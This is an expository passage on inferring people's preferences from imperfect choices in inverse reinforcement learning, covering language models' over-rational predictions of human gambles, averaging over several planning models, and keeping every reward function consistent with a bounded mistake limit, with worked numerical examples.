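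When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff. People's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule, and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were noisier, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had done.

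Using such a model would lead to conclusions that are too strong, the same error as assuming too high a β. Suppose people choose the better of two options 65 per cent of the time, but the language model predicts 95 per cent. One observed choice then shifts the odds on which option the person prefers by a factor of 19, when it should shift them by a factor of less than 2.

The five models also repeated Jern and colleagues' candy experiment, comparing the cards in pairs. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that language models, like people, tend to treat others as rational. The candy result is weaker evidence for this than the gambles, because several different choice rules had reproduced the candy rankings almost equally well. It suggests that a language model's inferences will look sensible to people, who may then miss the errors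 they share with it.

All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them with more capable ones, so the figures may not describe current models. Greater ability didn't reduce the problem within the group. With step-by-step reasoning, the correlation with the higher average payoff rose from 0.57 for Llama 3 8B, the smallest model, to 0.94 for GPT-4o. Anyone who wants to take likelihoods from a newer model can first run the same comparison with recorded human choices. That would show whether the model predicts people's gambles correctly, but not which gambles were mistakes.

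### Averaging over several planning models

An observer who can't find the right planning model could use several. The likelihood of a reward function is then an average of its likelihoods under each model, weighted by how probable he thinks each model is. Evans and colleagues did this with a few ways of discounting the future.

An agent chooses A twice as often as B and follows one of the three planning models from the earlier example: Boltzmann-rational with β = 2, Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.5, or a habit of picking A 70 per cent of the time regardless of preference. The table gives the probability that the agent prefers A. The last column assumes equal priors for the three models.

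| Choices observed | β = 2 | β = 0.5 | Habit | Average over all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Averaging prevents the unjustified certainty of the two Boltzmann models, but it also makes the answer vaguer, and in this case more data eventually makes it vaguer still. The agent picks A 67 per cent of the time, which is slightly closer to the habit model's prediction of 70 per cent than to the 62 per cent predicted by the Boltzmann model with β = 0.5. After 3,000 choices, this small difference in fit has shifted nearly all the weight to the habit model, under which choices reveal nothing about preferences. That conclusion would be right if the agent acted from habit, but an agent that preferred A and had a β of 0.69 would also pick A 67 per cent of the time.

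The result also depends on the prior over planning models. If the observer gives the habit model a prior probability of 0.1 and divides the rest equally among the other models, the answer after 300 choices is 0.79 instead of 0.62. Averaging covers only the models on the observer's list, so it doesn't protect against error if the agent is a minimiser and the list doesn't include one.

### Keeping every reward that fits an imperfect person

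It is possible to assume still less. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, don't specify how people make mistakes, only how much those mistakes can cost. For each person, they assume a limit ε on how far the person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. They then keep every reward function R that satisfies:

V\*(R) − V(π, R) ≤ ε

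V\*(R) is the best possible expected return, and V(π, R) is the return from the person's policy π. The answer is a set of reward functions, without probabilities.

Suppose the agent that chooses A two thirds of the time values A at up to 1 more or up to 1 less than B. If A is better by some amount, the agent loses a third of that amount per choice on average. If B is better, it loses two thirds. The observer can therefore conclude:

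| Largest average loss allowed, ε | How much more A could be worth than B |
|---|---|
| 0 | Exactly 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| 0.3 | −0.45 to 0.90 |
| 0.67 or more | −1 to 1 |

An observer who assumes the agent makes no mistakes gets a precise answer, that the agent is indifferent between the options, but this is wrong if the agent ever errs. Allowing for larger mistakes (a larger ε) widens the range of preferences that fit the behaviour, until it includes all of them. Indifference fits any behaviour, so no choice of ε excludes it, and in this example the observer can't tell which option the agent prefers without adding something else.

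Observing more people with the same preferences can narrow the range and never widens it. If someone else chooses A 95 per cent of the time and also loses at most 0.1, A can't be worth less than B by more than about 0.11, so the range for A's value minus B's becomes −0.11 to 0.30. Kim and colleagues prove that observing enough people with different strengths can narrow the possibilities to reward functions under which the best behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal, even if none of those people behaves nearly optimally.

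They demonstrated this on a grid with 20 shortcuts, using simulated people who each knew only one. Under the inferred rewards, the best possible behaviour fell short by 0.389 with one person, but by only 0.043 with all 20. Maximum entropy IRL barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it fits everyone's behaviour together and nearly everyone walks past any given shortcut.

To choose a single reward function from the set, Kim and colleagues take the one under which people most outperform a much worse policy, such as acting at random. In the example with A and B and an ε of 0.1, this gives a difference of 0.30, the strongest preference for A that the set allows. The rule assumes that people do much better than chance at getting what they want, an assumption that the set did not require.

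The limit ε has to be right. If A is worth 0.6 more to the agent, the agent's choices lose it 0.2 on average, and an observer who sets ε at 0.1 rules out the true difference. When the limit is unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a high one and lowering it while checking how well the results hold up.

For Bob, the answer to the original question depends on how strict the limit is. If he values his health far more than cigarettes, smoking is a large mistake. A strict limit rules out this explanation and leaves only reward functions under which smoking is nearly the best thing he can do, while a generous limit allows both explanations. To choose between the limits, the observer would need to know how large a mistake Bob could be making, which depends on what Bob wants.
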